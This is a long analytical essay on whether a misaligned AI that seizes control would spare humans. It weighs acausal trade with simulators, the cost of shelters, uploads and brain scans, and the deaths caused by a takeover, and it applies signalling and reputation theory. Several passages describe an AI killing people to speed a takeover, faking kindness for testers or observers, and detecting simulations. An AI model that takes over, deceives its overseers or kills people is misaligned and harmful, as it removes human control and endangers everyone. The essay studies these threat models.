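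The break-even for a consistent AI looks similar. Let *w* be the share of comparable worlds in which humans succeed, and *R* the total number of planets that each successful world gives away. If the AI values planets in other worlds as much as those in its own, it should spare Earth when *w* × *R* exceeds 1 − *w*. If humans succeed in one world in a thousand, *R* must exceed 999. If they succeed in one in a billion, each successful world must give away about a billion planets, which is still only one for every ten million stars in the smallest domain that Hanson and colleagues predict. The offer can therefore be worth accepting even under rather pessimistic views about alignment, as long as the AI gives up only one planet.

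### Waiting to find out

It seems better for the AI to spare everyone for now, become smarter, and decide what to do with them once it knows whether its world is real. A commenter on Matolcsi's proposal suggested a version of this, in which the AI waits until it can run powerful simulations of its own, then kills humans if the trade turns out not to work.

Under Matolcsi's rules, an AI that harms nobody but investigates before binding itself has failed and gets the server, so waiting loses it ten planets in a simulation and saves it one in reality. Binding itself at once is again better only if *s* exceeds 1 in 11. If the AI suspects that half of the simulators would give it the ten planets anyway, that threshold rises to 1 in 6. The early deadline therefore works only if the AI believes that the simulators will enforce it.

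Waiting may also save the AI little. Another commenter replied that most of the burden of keeping humans alive comes early, while the AI is expanding its industry and has to work around them. By the time it can settle the question, most of that burden has passed. It would then have only a slight reason to kill them, though it might also have no remaining reason to keep them.

An AI might work out whether it is in a simulation before it has bound itself. Soares argued in a 2022 essay on decision theory that an AI would recognise the real world when it reached it, because reality contains far more computing power than today's humans could put into a simulation. A real stock market's response to superhuman trading, for example, might be hard to fake without simulating a great many human brains. Matolcsi grants this for simulators at our level of technology, but not for a civilisation that spans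 galaxies and can tamper with the AI's sensors and even its thoughts. The AI cannot know how much computing power exists outside its world, where the laws of physics may be different. Soares still thinks that even a superintelligence would find it hard to fool another one without interfering heavily with the other's internal checks.

To make this commitment, the AI must reliably change its own goals and keep them fixed in its successors, which requires solving the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs. He thinks this requirement adds little burden because a prudent AI would solve the problem before building successors anyway.

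### Whether there are winners, and whether they would pay

Soares accepts that some copies of an AI may be in simulations, but sees no particular reason for the simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the AI would ask who is likely to simulate this particular moment on Earth. Descendants of Earth are obvious candidates, and those who stayed loyal to humans have at least as much reason to run such a simulation as misaligned AIs do. The proposal was also published before anyone knew whether alignment would succeed, so people in similar worlds where it did succeed have probably thought of it too. This makes rewards for sparing humans more likely than rewards for corkscrews, though it does not show that *s* is high.

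The next dispute is about how rare the winners are. Soares frames this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Even if humanity has a 20 per cent chance of success, it may not succeed in 20 per cent of the branches that start from here, because the outcome may already be nearly settled without our knowing which way. If humanity wins only when 75 events with even odds all go right, the winning branches are one in 2 to the power 75, or about one in 4 × 10²². Each would then have to give up more than 10,000 planets for every star in the largest domain that Hanson and colleagues predict. Soares later explained that he had not meant 75 as an estimate. It is roughly the number of events at which the winners could not secure a single star for the losers even if they gave up everything they had.

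Matolcsi replies that the branches could have split from ours 200 years ago instead of now, provided that the people in them were similar enough to think of the same scheme. Soares agrees that 75 events would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, since small changes then would have led to different people being born. But he thinks going further back creates another problem, because the people who care about us most are in branches that split from ours recently, and nearly all of them die when we do. People in branches that split off long ago survive more often, but they have far more lost worlds to rescue. Matolcsi answers that there are also more survivors, so only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters. Neither has much evidence about what that ratio is.

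Soares gave up one argument after the two tried to agree terms for a bet. He had claimed that distant winners could not distinguish the civilisations that really existed and died from the vast number that only might have, so they would direct nearly all their offers at the wrong AIs. He now accepts that winners could wait until a real species in their own territory was about to launch a misaligned AI, and test that AI. Even if the winners' simulations were less accurate, AIs that could not tell simulation from reality would control more of the universe overall by accepting the offer. Soares still thinks the scheme amounts to selling humans to aliens, who could just as well reveal themselves and buy them openly, and he expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant.

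Winners may also exist but refuse to trade. Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, in which case winners would do better keeping their resources. Matolcsi agrees that the trade is bad for people who value resources strictly in proportion to their amount, because it gives up ten planets to save one. But many people don't think that way, and a small faction willing to give up some planets for an Earth would be enough.

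A commenter doubted that anyone can make such a promise now on behalf of people who have already survived, and compared it to a child's vow to spend a fortune on comic books as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult would usually keep the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. The commenter replied that even this fraction may matter more to future people than it does to us, because they will have uses for every extra planet. Matolcsi later promised only to argue for the scheme and contribute to it, unless a serious new objection appears. The AI has to predict what people in that position would do, and a vow made beforehand is only weak evidence of that.

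### The cost of delay

The AI may give up more than one planet by sparing Earth, because using up the whole Earth might let it launch its probes sooner. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, so ten planets would not compensate the AI for a year's delay.

Those galaxies make up only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Even if expanding aliens are also taking territory, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. He thinks enough people now alive would want to protect their families that the winners would commit as much as one part in 10 million of their resources, which would restore the ratio of ten to one.

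But it would not restore the winners' ability to make up for being rare. They could give the AI ten planets many times over without noticing, but compensating it for a year's delay would take a far larger share of their resources. If humans succeed in one world in a thousand, a consistent AI would want each successful world to hand over about one part in 100,000 of its resources, a hundred times what Matolcsi has in mind. If they succeed in one in 100 million, the winners would have to hand over everything. The dispute about rarity therefore matters much more if the AI is in a hurry.

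Matolcsi doubts that the AI would be in such a hurry. A careful AI would want to think for some time before sending out probes it might lose control of, and it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime. A commenter objected that delay is also dangerous, since it gives somebody more time to build a hostile AI. Like Greenblatt, Matolcsi concedes that a modest incentive would not stop an AI from killing people to speed up its takeover, but he does not see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help it. The offer might therefore mainly save people who are not in the AI's way.

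### Simulators who want something else

A paperclip maximiser that had conquered its own universe could also run simulations, and reward young AIs for ignoring humans and making paperclips. One commenter argued that if AIs usually win, they will have far more resources than the few human winners and can easily run more simulations. Matolcsi replies that the simulations take few resources compared with the rewards. An AI that values every planet equally would gain nothing by giving up ten planets to have one more covered in paperclips. Humans would give up ten planets for one Earth because they care far more about it. Simulators who want something else as badly as humans want Earth could offer larger rewards than humans do, but Matolcsi expects few such simulators to have a particular interest in our world.

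Simulators who reward ruthlessness weaken the case for sparing Earth, just as aliens who admire ruthlessness do. Suppose the AI sees a 20 per cent chance that it is in a simulation run by kind simulators, who would give it ten planets for sparing humans, and a 12 per cent chance that its simulators are ruthless and would give it ten planets for killing them. The remaining 68 per cent is the chance that it is in reality, where sparing Earth means giving up one planet. On average, sparing Earth then gains the AI 0.8 of a planet and loses it 0.68, so it should spare Earth. If the chance of ruthless simulators is 14 per cent and that of reality is 66 per cent, the gain falls to 0.6, which is less than the loss of 0.66, and the AI should not spare Earth.

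Another commenter pointed out that if an AI should spare humans in case their descendants are running its world, then humans should be kind to crows in case the descendants of clever crows are running ours. Matolcsi accepts this as a slight extra reason to treat animals well. But the case for crows is weaker, because no crows ever planned to reward primates for sparing them, while humans who survive the arrival of superintelligence will remember having feared for their families.

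The simulators' ethics also limit which AIs they can influence. Matolcsi wants every being they create to end up glad that it existed. An AI that was constantly miserable could conclude that such people would never have simulated it, and that it could safely kill humans. He would rather accept this risk than create miserable AIs to remove it. Decent simulators also could not give ten planets to an AI that meant to commit atrocities there, so they would have to find something else it wanted.

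### What a simulator can see

A simulator, unlike aliens at a distant border, can see more than the AI chooses to show. In the worked case, it can have the complete record, including the deaths of almost 7 billion people who were never scanned. It could also examine the AI's code to learn whether the AI means to keep the settlers alive or is only waiting for the observer to leave. Staging a happy settlement would be pointless because the simulator would have watched the AI build it.

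A simulator can also reach its verdict as soon as the AI makes a binding commitment, so the test does not require a remnant that lasts for 200 million years. But if the AI is in the real world, its commitment still holds. If the AI kept people only as a display for aliens, it could abandon them once it decided that no aliens were coming, so people protected by the commitment would be safer.

Two simulators with the same complete record could still reach opposite verdicts. Turchin imagines a tester who wants an AI that is kind to its creators without expecting a reward. The tester leaves only faint hints of the test, because an AI with clear proof of it would just pretend to be kind. Matolcsi's simulators do not ask why the AI spared people. An AI that committed to sparing people in the hope of receiving ten planets would pass Matolcsi's test, but it would fail Turchin's if the simulator could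 read its motives.

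## Choosing what to keep, and what each choice costs

An AI that wants to be judged well still has to decide what to keep as evidence. It could leave Earth as it is, or move people into shelters and use the planet for something else. It could run people as simulations, or store their brain scans without running them. Some of these options take far more material than others, but the material matters less than the other drawbacks.

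### What a person weighs

Turchin estimates what it would take to keep people physically alive. By his figures the International Space Station weighs 300 tons and supports six people, which is 50 tons each. An AI could build much lighter habitats, so he allows 10 tons per person, or roughly 10¹¹ tons for everyone. Earth weighs 6 × 10²¹ tons and makes up about half of the solid material within easy reach in the inner Solar System. The share needed is therefore

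10¹¹ ÷ (1.2 × 10²²) ≈ 10⁻¹¹,

or one part in 100 billion. That is 100,000 times less than the millionth of its resources that Turchin asks an AI to spend on imitating benevolence.

At 10 tons per person, the 10,000 settlers in the worked case need 100,000 tons, about the weight of a large aircraft carrier. Turchin thinks a base of a few thousand tons would be enough for a small group, but at the same rate it would hold only a few hundred people.

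For stored data, Turchin needs only a few milligrams of advanced computing material, which could hold exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). That is too little to store a billion people. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives a common estimate of the information in a human brain, hundreds of terabytes, which could be off by a factor of ten either way. Present methods of storing data in DNA fit hundreds of thousands of terabytes into a gram. If a brain holds 300 terabytes and a gram of DNA holds 300,000, one scan takes a milligram and the billion scans in the worked case take a ton. At Turchin's higher density, they would take about 300 grams. Even with DNA's lower density, a living person needs about ten billion times as much material as a stored one.

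*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one emulated person on present technology would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a standard AI chip, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The simulated town of 100,000 people would need one to four billion of these chips. At 700 watts a chip, they would draw 0.7 to 2.8 trillion watts. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates that all 8 billion human bodies together run on 0.8 trillion watts, so simulating one town on today's hardware could take more power than all living human bodies use. Computers would have to be much better for simulated humans to use less power than living ones, as people usually assume they would. A superintelligence would presumably build such computers. Even if it didn't, the town would use less than one part in 100 trillion of the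 Sun's output.

### Why delay costs more than material

All these amounts are shares of a single solar system, and the AI may eventually control a vast number of solar systems. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* therefore concentrates on lost time, since galaxies move out of reach while the AI's probes wait. Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Keeping everyone physically alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, while keeping people only as uploads (scanned minds that a computer can run) might take about a trillionth.

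The AI expands its industry at full speed until it can build shelters for everyone. The delay comes when it builds them and moves people in, because it slows down where necessary so that heat and pollution don't kill anyone still outside. Once everybody is inside, it finishes the expansion, and it can improve the shelters later as it grows richer. To leave Earth habitable, it would have to do more of its early growth in space, which Greenblatt thinks would add less than three years and probably less than one.

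Turchin also thinks keeping Earth intact is the choice that would require the AI to give up the most. The planet weighs about as much as Mercury, Venus and Mars together, so an AI in a hurry to surround the Sun with collectors would want to take it apart. But lifting material out of Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy, and the asteroids may be a better place to mine. Earth may also be rare enough to be worth studying whole. Turchin recommends that the AI leave it alone.

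Toby Ord's calculation, that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, allows a rough comparison:

| What the AI keeps | Likely delay | Share of all resources | What it could still change to later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth intact | Probably under 1 year, at most 3 | 2 to 6 parts in 10 billion | Anything below |
| Everyone in shelters | Probably under 1 month | Under 2 parts in 100 billion | Scans, or a rebuilt Earth |
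| Everyone as uploads | About 2 days, if scanning is very fast | 1 part in a trillion | Rebuilt people in a rebuilt world |

These shares assume that nobody else is taking galaxies. If expanding aliens are, a year's delay could lose up to one part in 100 million by Matolcsi's upper limit, fifty times as much as without them. At that rate, spending a month in shelters would lose nearly a billionth, and keeping Earth intact would lose well over the billionth that Greenblatt budgets for it.

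In a long exchange under Greenblatt's notes, Raymond Arnold (Raemon), whose pessimistic odds on trade appeared earlier, was surprised that keeping living people in shelters should take only about a thousand times as much as keeping uploads. He reasoned that people who go on living and having children indefinitely seem to need vastly more than files that nobody opens. Greenblatt replied that this upkeep is negligible, because even a whole star, given to humanity permanently, would be less than 10⁻²⁰ of everything the AI could own. The initial delay matters instead, whether the AI is gathering living people into shelters or gathering and scanning people before they die. Greenblatt now thinks these delays are comparable. The AI also gives up whatever it would have gained by killing people during the takeover, and this loss is the same for both options, so counting it narrows the gap further.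 Arnold largely accepted this.

In the worked case, the settlement weighs 100,000 times as much as the archive, but the archive might even delay the AI longer. A trillionth of the reachable universe corresponds to a delay of about two days, which is not long to scan a billion brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that preparing, slicing and scanning a single human brain will take months with foreseeable methods. To finish a billion in one month, a million machines would each have to complete a brain every 43 minutes. The AI could instead freeze the brains and scan them later. If it doesn't, the archive may well hold it up longer than the settlement does, since 10,000 people can be housed quickly.

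### Giving up galaxies

A tiny share of the reachable universe is still enormous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable and that delay loses one of them every few years. Ord's figure is about three a year. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, these rates mean the AI loses roughly 1,000 to 10,000 stars each second it waits. Waiting a month for the shelters would lose it billions of stars.

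The commenter who compared humans to five-cent apples thought no AI would give up so much for a slight preference, unless each extra galaxy mattered much less to it than the one before. Another measured the loss in computing. Suppose a comfortable life takes up 100 times a person's weight in matter, and the AI could turn this matter into the best computer physics seems to allow. Each second of that life would then deprive the AI of about 10³⁹ operations, which all the world's present computers would need roughly 3 billion years to perform. The commenter concluded that an AI would not keep anyone in the flesh.

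Greenblatt meant the billionth as a share, which an AI with this kind of care would still give up after learning that it was extremely rich. Few people, even those with broadly utilitarian views, would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A third participant in the discussion found it absurd to expect this of a superintelligence, because a mind that ignored scale so thoroughly would be bad at many other things. Greenblatt thought it plausible that an AI would not value galaxies simply by their number, but did not claim certainty.

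An AI that values galaxies strictly by their number can still have reason to keep humans for show if its reward is a share of its domain, such as a better border with a neighbour. The number of galaxies then drops out of the condition *p* × *V* > *c*, because the reward (*V*) and what the AI gives up for the display (*c*) both grow in proportion to the size of the universe. The objection does succeed against rewards of a fixed size, such as Matolcsi's ten planets, which would make up for only about a thousandth of a second of delay.

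The galaxies the AI loses are the most distant ones it could have reached, so how much the loss matters depends on what the AI wants. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* shows that if a civilisation spreads at about 26 per cent of the speed of light, half of its final territory will be too far away ever to send a signal home, and at higher speeds far more than half. Losing those galaxies matters to an AI that wants paperclips to exist, no matter where, but much less to one that wants to know things or to gather material in one place. Even that AI still loses something, because the region that can report back also shrinks while it waits.

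Yudkowsky used his comparison with Bernard Arnault only to answer the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is large. If Arnault spent $77 on one thing after another until his money ran out, he would pay for fewer than three billion things. There are far more possible things than that, so any particular one would almost certainly get nothing.

Unlike Arnault, an AI that keeps a display has a reason to give something up, because it expects to get more back. This also answers Arnold's worry about kindness, which is that an AI that cares slightly about humans may care as much about countless other things and run out of resources before it reaches us. A display doesn't use up the resources set aside for good causes, since on average it leaves the AI with more than it started with.

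### Impatient AIs and AIs in a race

Greenblatt accepts that a slight motive would fail if a month's delay were worth much more to the AI than one part in a million. An AI that discounts the future by just 0.0012 per cent a year, which is extremely patient by human standards, loses a millionth in a month. At 1 per cent a year, a month's delay loses one part in 1,200, so even an immediate prize of a thousandth of its domain would have to be more than 80 per cent certain to justify the delay.

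Greenblatt offers the consolation that impatient AIs are less dangerous in the first place. Much of what they want will have lost its value by the time they complete a takeover, so they have less reason to attempt one and more reason to accept a deal with humans. This may be right, but although it would make takeovers by such AIs rarer, it wouldn't help people living under one that had already taken over.

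Rivalry could have the same effect on an AI that is perfectly patient. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, suggests that an economy run entirely by robots might double in about a year at first, and eventually in a few weeks or less. If two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and one stops growing for a month to build shelters, its share of the total falls from half to a third. It loses a third of everything it would have had, and no plausible audience would make up for that loss.

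The loss disappears if both stop together. In AI 2027, the leading American and Chinese systems reach a similar agreement, though not for the benefit of humans, when they design a joint successor that serves both their goals. Superintelligences that can do that can presumably agree to pause for a month. It is less clear that either would suggest it, since each would have to want the shelters.

An AI in a hurry has the most to gain from keeping the remnant small. It might be willing to wait an hour to keep 10,000 people, but not a month to keep 8 billion.

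### The danger humans pose during a takeover

The AI's largest possible loss is failing to take over. Everything it will ever own depends on winning, so even a slight change in its chances outweighs anything it could save on shelters. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance of a reward for sparing people, worth a thousandth of its domain. Sparing them is then worth a billionth of its domain. If killing them raised its chance of a successful takeover by more than one in a billion, it would do better to kill them. The possible reward therefore protects almost nobody while the outcome is in doubt. If anything protects people at that stage, it is the chance that killing them would be bad tactics.

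Turchin argues that for a young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, the risk that humans will switch it off matters perhaps a billion times more than the value of their atoms. But trying to kill them all would provoke the resistance it needs to avoid. The AI would be safer if it made itself too robust for any human weapon to hurt. Until then, it could get what it wants from people by selling them anti-ageing medicines.

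Several commenters on Greenblatt's notes expected the opposite. An AI only a little cleverer than humanity has to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. One commenter thought it would release an engineered virus as soon as there were enough robots to do without people, because every later step would then be easier to plan. Another feared that it would start a nuclear war, which is deadlier to humans than to machines. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and pointed out that human coups often kill few people, because violence makes the reaction harder to predict. Others objected that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want a population to rule. Greenblatt estimates that, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction, the takeover kills about a quarter of people on average and has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

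A 2026 reply to Greenblatt argues that a takeover is unlikely to kill an intermediate share of humanity. People who could see the oceans heating up would fight, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Societies under attack also tend to hold up for a while and then fail all at once. Hospitals and power grids keep deaths down until they collapse, and then deaths soar. Similarly, about half of fatal airliner crashes kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill an intermediate share. The reply's estimate of expected deaths after a takeover is about 89 per cent of humanity, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent.

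This is a good argument against the idea that billions of people would walk quietly into shelters, but it is much weaker against the idea of keeping a small remnant alive. The reply's category for extinction also includes the survival of a tiny fraction of people in zoo-like conditions, which covers the worked case of 10,000 people alive out of 8 billion. An AI can fight a war of extermination and still set aside a few thousand people whom it already controls. The chance that sparing them would upset the takeover may really be less than one in a billion.

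### How few people would be enough

A few thousand sloths would be enough to save the species, and roughly the same is true of humans if the AI only wants a population that can sustain itself. A small group is also easy to supervise. In a space habitat, the AI would control the air and would notice long before anyone there had built a second superintelligence. Soares expected the AI to leave no one alive because survivors might build one.

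Keeping 10,000 people rather than all of humanity saves the AI time, as well as trouble during the takeover. If it takes an hour to put them somewhere safe, the delay loses about two parts in 100 trillion of the reachable universe, several hundred times less than a month's delay would. The saving in material is irrelevant, since housing all of humanity takes only one part in 100 billion of the nearby matter.

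An observer who would have rewarded the AI for sparing 8 billion people may offer nothing for 10,000, or may punish it for not sparing the rest. The AI also loses the approval of observers who care about whales and forests as much as people and would be satisfied only with an intact Earth. Keeping so few people might not persuade anyone at all. But an AI that has already killed most of humanity to win can no longer spare everyone, so it gives up almost nothing by keeping a small group.

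### Living people, running minds or stored scans

Arnold and Greenblatt also disagreed about what form a remnant would take, and here neither persuaded the other.

Arnold thinks the AI would store people, because when it has to decide, it does not yet know who is out there, what they want, or whether it can trade with them. A stored copy keeps the most options open. The AI can offer it to collectors, researchers, zookeepers and altruists, and their competition may raise the price. If a buyer wants humans living under their own sun, the AI can rebuild the Solar System and put them back. It loses only the buyers who insist on an original that was never interrupted, which Arnold considers a weirdly specific thing to want. An AI that kept only living people in their natural state could sell only to those few buyers.

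Arnold also doubts that generous aliens would defer to human wishes, because they might be about as far above us as we are above trees. A person who is kind to a tree does not ask its opinion, and might well move it to what looks like a better spot. Well-meaning aliens might similarly conclude that humans are better off as uploads, perhaps with a standard of living a thousand times higher than a shelter could provide. Arnold thinks many people would agree if they thought about it for a month.

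Greenblatt answers that those who spend resources to keep humans alive will mostly do so because they care what humans want. Many people regard being scanned against their will as death. Avoiding this where possible is a natural rule for anyone who cares about them at all, and it takes hardly any extra resources. Some observers might even spend resources specifically to prevent what humans would consider as bad as death. Arnold grants that many different minds might independently come to respect others' boundaries, but thinks this principle could be applied in many ways.

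A reader of the version on Redwood Research's site raised a doubt that affects both positions. Even kind aliens would trade for our survival only if they would regret the loss of humans in particular, even if a trillion other happy beings existed instead. The reader put the chance that trade with aliens, ordinary or acausal, would save us at 5 to 10 per cent.

Arnold's case is good if the AI wants something to sell, but weaker if it wants to prove how it behaved. An observer judging the AI cares a great deal about how it got the scans, while a collector does not. An AI that kills its creators and rebuilds them when a visitor approaches can still have living humans, but it did not spare its creators, and nothing it does later can change that. The reader's doubt about substitutes is also weaker here, because a trillion happy strangers are no evidence of how the AI treated the people who made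 it.

Suppose again that the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance of meeting an observer with a reward worth a thousandth of its domain, and that some of these observers will reward it only for keeping people alive. If sheltering everyone takes a month and scanning everyone takes two days, sheltering is worth the extra delay when more than roughly one in sixty of those observers insist on living people. If the AI adds only a settlement of 10,000 people to its archive of scans, which adds an hour's delay, one in 40,000 is enough. If scanning takes as long as sheltering, as Greenblatt suspects, even a tiny share of such observers would justify sheltering everyone.

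The AI therefore has little reason to choose only one form. The mixture in the worked case would be a sensible hedge, with an archive for the collectors and a settlement for those who want to see survivors. If the scanning method slices the brain, no one can be in both, so the AI would have to decide whom to scan and whom to keep alive.

The simulated town is harder to explain. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes observed that the AI could leave its uploads paused until it met somebody who valued them, and that people who are never restarted are in effect dead. Greenblatt agreed with the second point, but expected the AI to run the uploads if it had any motive to, because doing so would take very few resources on a cosmic scale. Even on today's chips, running all billion scans in the worked case would take less than one part in ten billion of the Sun's output. If the AI still keeps 999,900,000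 of them paused, it must think that a running town of 100,000 impresses observers as much as a running nation would, or that some buyers prefer their copies untouched.

### Killing reversibly

If an AI decides to kill people anyway, Turchin asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing their brains, or at least scanning them and keeping the data almost forever, so that it can rebuild them if it later finds a use for them. Matter and computing will probably be less scarce for it in the far future, which would make rebuilding easier. He also asks it to wait as long as possible, to make the deaths painless, and to use a quantum random number generator to give humanity a very small chance of survival. On the many-worlds interpretation, people would then still be alive in some branches.

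The request for reversibility is well chosen because it appeals to the AI's caution and requires almost nothing of it. But it has the same limit as Arnold's proposal. Freezing a brain preserves the person's usefulness to the AI, but people disagree about whether the person survives. Freezing also depends on how the AI kills people, since robots can collect brains soon after a plague, but a nuclear war destroys many of them.

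In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the essay's author suggests that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could keep even less, storing genetic data and the contents of the internet without scanning anyone. Later, when humans were no longer in the way, it would grow new ones and have AIs play their parents and neighbours until a real society had formed. Everyone now alive would be dead, but in the author's view humanity would still have a future. An honest AI could not use the new humans as proof of good conduct toward its creators, because none of the creators would be among them.

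The best-known fictional case falls between these. In AI 2027's ending in which the race continues, the joint successor, Consensus-1, has humanity's trust and most of the world's industry by 2030. For about three months it builds around the areas where people live, then finds the people too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the rest. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival.

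This AI is patient by human standards, and by the time it strikes, the people it kills are barely a threat. Greenblatt cites the scenario as one in which killing hardly helped the takeover. By the estimates above, Consensus-1 could have moved everyone into shelters by accepting another month's delay, or kept 10,000 people alive by accepting an hour's, but it keeps no one alive. It also has good theoretical grounds to expect no aliens within 50 million light years of the galaxy's edge, so any audience is remote, and scans of people would last until a meeting at least as well as living people would. It does create some creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They sit in something like offices, read reports of what the AI is doing, and approve of all of it. The AI creates them to satisfy its own leftover drives, not because any outside observer has asked for them.

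## Whether a cheap display tells an observer anything

An observer who reaches the settlement in the worked case finds 10,000 people alive and can work out that the AI gave up almost nothing to keep them. The observer must decide whether to trade with the AI, avoid it or arm against it, and so wants to know whether it is benevolent, calculating or reckless. Suppose for now that the settlement is genuine and the observer sees it accurately.

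### How an act can reveal what kind of agent performed it

The standard theory comes from the job market, where an employer cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how education could signal productivity even if it taught nothing useful. In his example, a weaker worker is worth 1 to the employer and a stronger worker is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a weaker worker *y*, in money and effort, and a stronger worker half as much.

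Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *e* units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who qualifies keeps 2 − *e*, which is less than 1 if *e* is above 1. A stronger worker who qualifies keeps 2 − *e*/2, which is more than 1 if *e* is below 2. If *e* is between 1 and 2, only the stronger workers get the education, so the employer can identify them without error.

Economists call this a separating outcome because different kinds of agent act differently, so an observer can tell them apart. In a pooling outcome they act alike, so the act carries no information. Suppose half the workers are weaker and the employer requires only 0.4 of education. Everyone qualifies, so the employer pays them all the average, 1.5. A weaker worker keeps 1.1, more than the 1 he would earn without qualifying. Spence observes that such a requirement can last even though it serves no purpose.

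An act therefore separates good types from bad only if the bad types would lose more by performing it than the reward is worth to them. The good types must lose less than the reward is worth, or nobody will perform the act. If education were available only in amounts of one or three units, it would not distinguish stronger workers from weaker ones, because one unit would be too little to deter the weaker workers and three would be too much for the stronger ones.

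The workers in Spence's model don't need to think of themselves as signalling. Similarly, a benevolent AI might keep people alive without considering observers, and an observer could still learn something from its doing so.

### Why a display cannot prove benevolence

A calculating agent keeps people for show only if the expected reward, *p* × *V*, exceeds *c*, the share of its resources this takes. The display proves benevolence only if calculating agents would not bother with it, which requires *c* to exceed *p* × *V*. These conditions cannot both hold. A display that is worthwhile for one calculating agent is worthwhile for any other in the same position, so an observer cannot conclude from the display that an AI is benevolent.

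Suppose a good reputation is worth 1 per cent of a calculating AI's resources and the display uses a billionth of them. If the AI is sure to meet an observer, it gets back ten million times what it uses. If it thinks the chance is only one in a million, it still gets back ten times as much on average.

Like Spence's stronger workers, who find education easier, a benevolent agent finds the display easier because it likes having people alive. But this can save it little more than the billionth that the display takes, while the reward is 1 per cent, so the difference is far too small to tell benevolent agents from others.

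Observers could give less in return for a display that proves so little. Suppose they would give 1 per cent to an AI they knew to be benevolent, and proportionately less when in doubt. Suppose also that 10 per cent of AIs are benevolent, 60 per cent are calculating and 30 per cent are reckless, and that the first two groups always keep somebody alive while the third never does. An AI with a display then has a one in seven chance of being benevolent, so observers give it about 0.14 per cent. That is still more than a million times what the display uses. Calculating AIs would stop keeping anyone alive only if observers thought the chance of benevolence was below one in ten million.

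Spence's employers can also correct their beliefs, because they hire repeatedly and learn how productive each worker is. An observer in space may meet only a handful of AIs in its history, and may have to wait millions of years to see how they turn out. It therefore has to rely mostly on theory, and the AI has to guess which theory it holds.

### What an observer can still learn

A display that fails to prove benevolence may still be good evidence of something else. Suppose the observer's starting beliefs match the same proportions of benevolent, calculating and reckless AIs. These proportions are only illustrative, as are the chances in the second column below, which allow for AIs of each kind that do something unusual. An observer who sees a small remnant updates each starting belief by multiplying it by the chance that an AI of that kind would leave one, then dividing by the sum of the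 three products.

| Kind of agent | Belief before looking | Chance of leaving only a small remnant | Product | Belief after seeing a small remnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Calculating | 60% | 90% | 54% | 98.5% |
| Reckless | 30% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The small remnant counts against benevolence, because a benevolent agent would normally have kept everyone. The 5 per cent allows for benevolent agents that tried to keep everyone and failed, perhaps because another AI had killed most people before they could stop it. But the remnant almost rules out recklessness, whose probability falls from nearly one in three to about one in 180.

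These conclusions don't depend much on the exact numbers. A small remnant would raise the chance that the agent is benevolent only if benevolent agents left one in more than 60 per cent of cases. If most calculating agents expect no observers, and only one in ten makes a display, the chance that the agent is benevolent still falls, to about 7 per cent, and the chance that it is reckless falls to about 4 per cent.

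Ruling out recklessness could be enough to change what the observer does. Suppose the observer gains 1 from a treaty with a benevolent or calculating AI and loses 5 from a treaty with a reckless one. It expects to lose 0.8 by signing before it sees the settlement, and to gain about 0.97 afterward. It therefore signs, even though the settlement has made it think the AI is less likely to be benevolent.

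This calculation assumes that a calculating agent keeps treaties, but such an agent keeps them only while they serve its goals. The observer therefore also needs to know how long the treaty will serve those goals.

### How long a calculating agent behaves well

Spence had in mind people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. An AI that expects to deal with many observers might build one. Economists have studied such reputations using Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, in which a monopolist has shops in several towns and, in each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open one. If a rival does, the monopolist loses more by starting a price war than by sharing the town, but it might fight the early rivals anyway to deter later ones.

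Selten showed that this fails if everyone knows exactly what the monopolist wants. In the last town, the monopolist has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market. Because that outcome is settled, a price war in the second-last town would deter nobody, so the monopolist shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson (1982) found in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a slight doubt about the monopolist's motives is enough to prevent this. In one example, the rivals see one chance in a thousand that the monopolist enjoys fighting. A rival then stays out as long as more than ten towns remain, because even a monopolist that hates fighting would fight to appear to enjoy it. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found much the same result when rivals slightly suspect that the monopolist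 follows a fixed rule of always fighting. They define a player's reputation as the beliefs about its hidden traits that others use to predict its behaviour.

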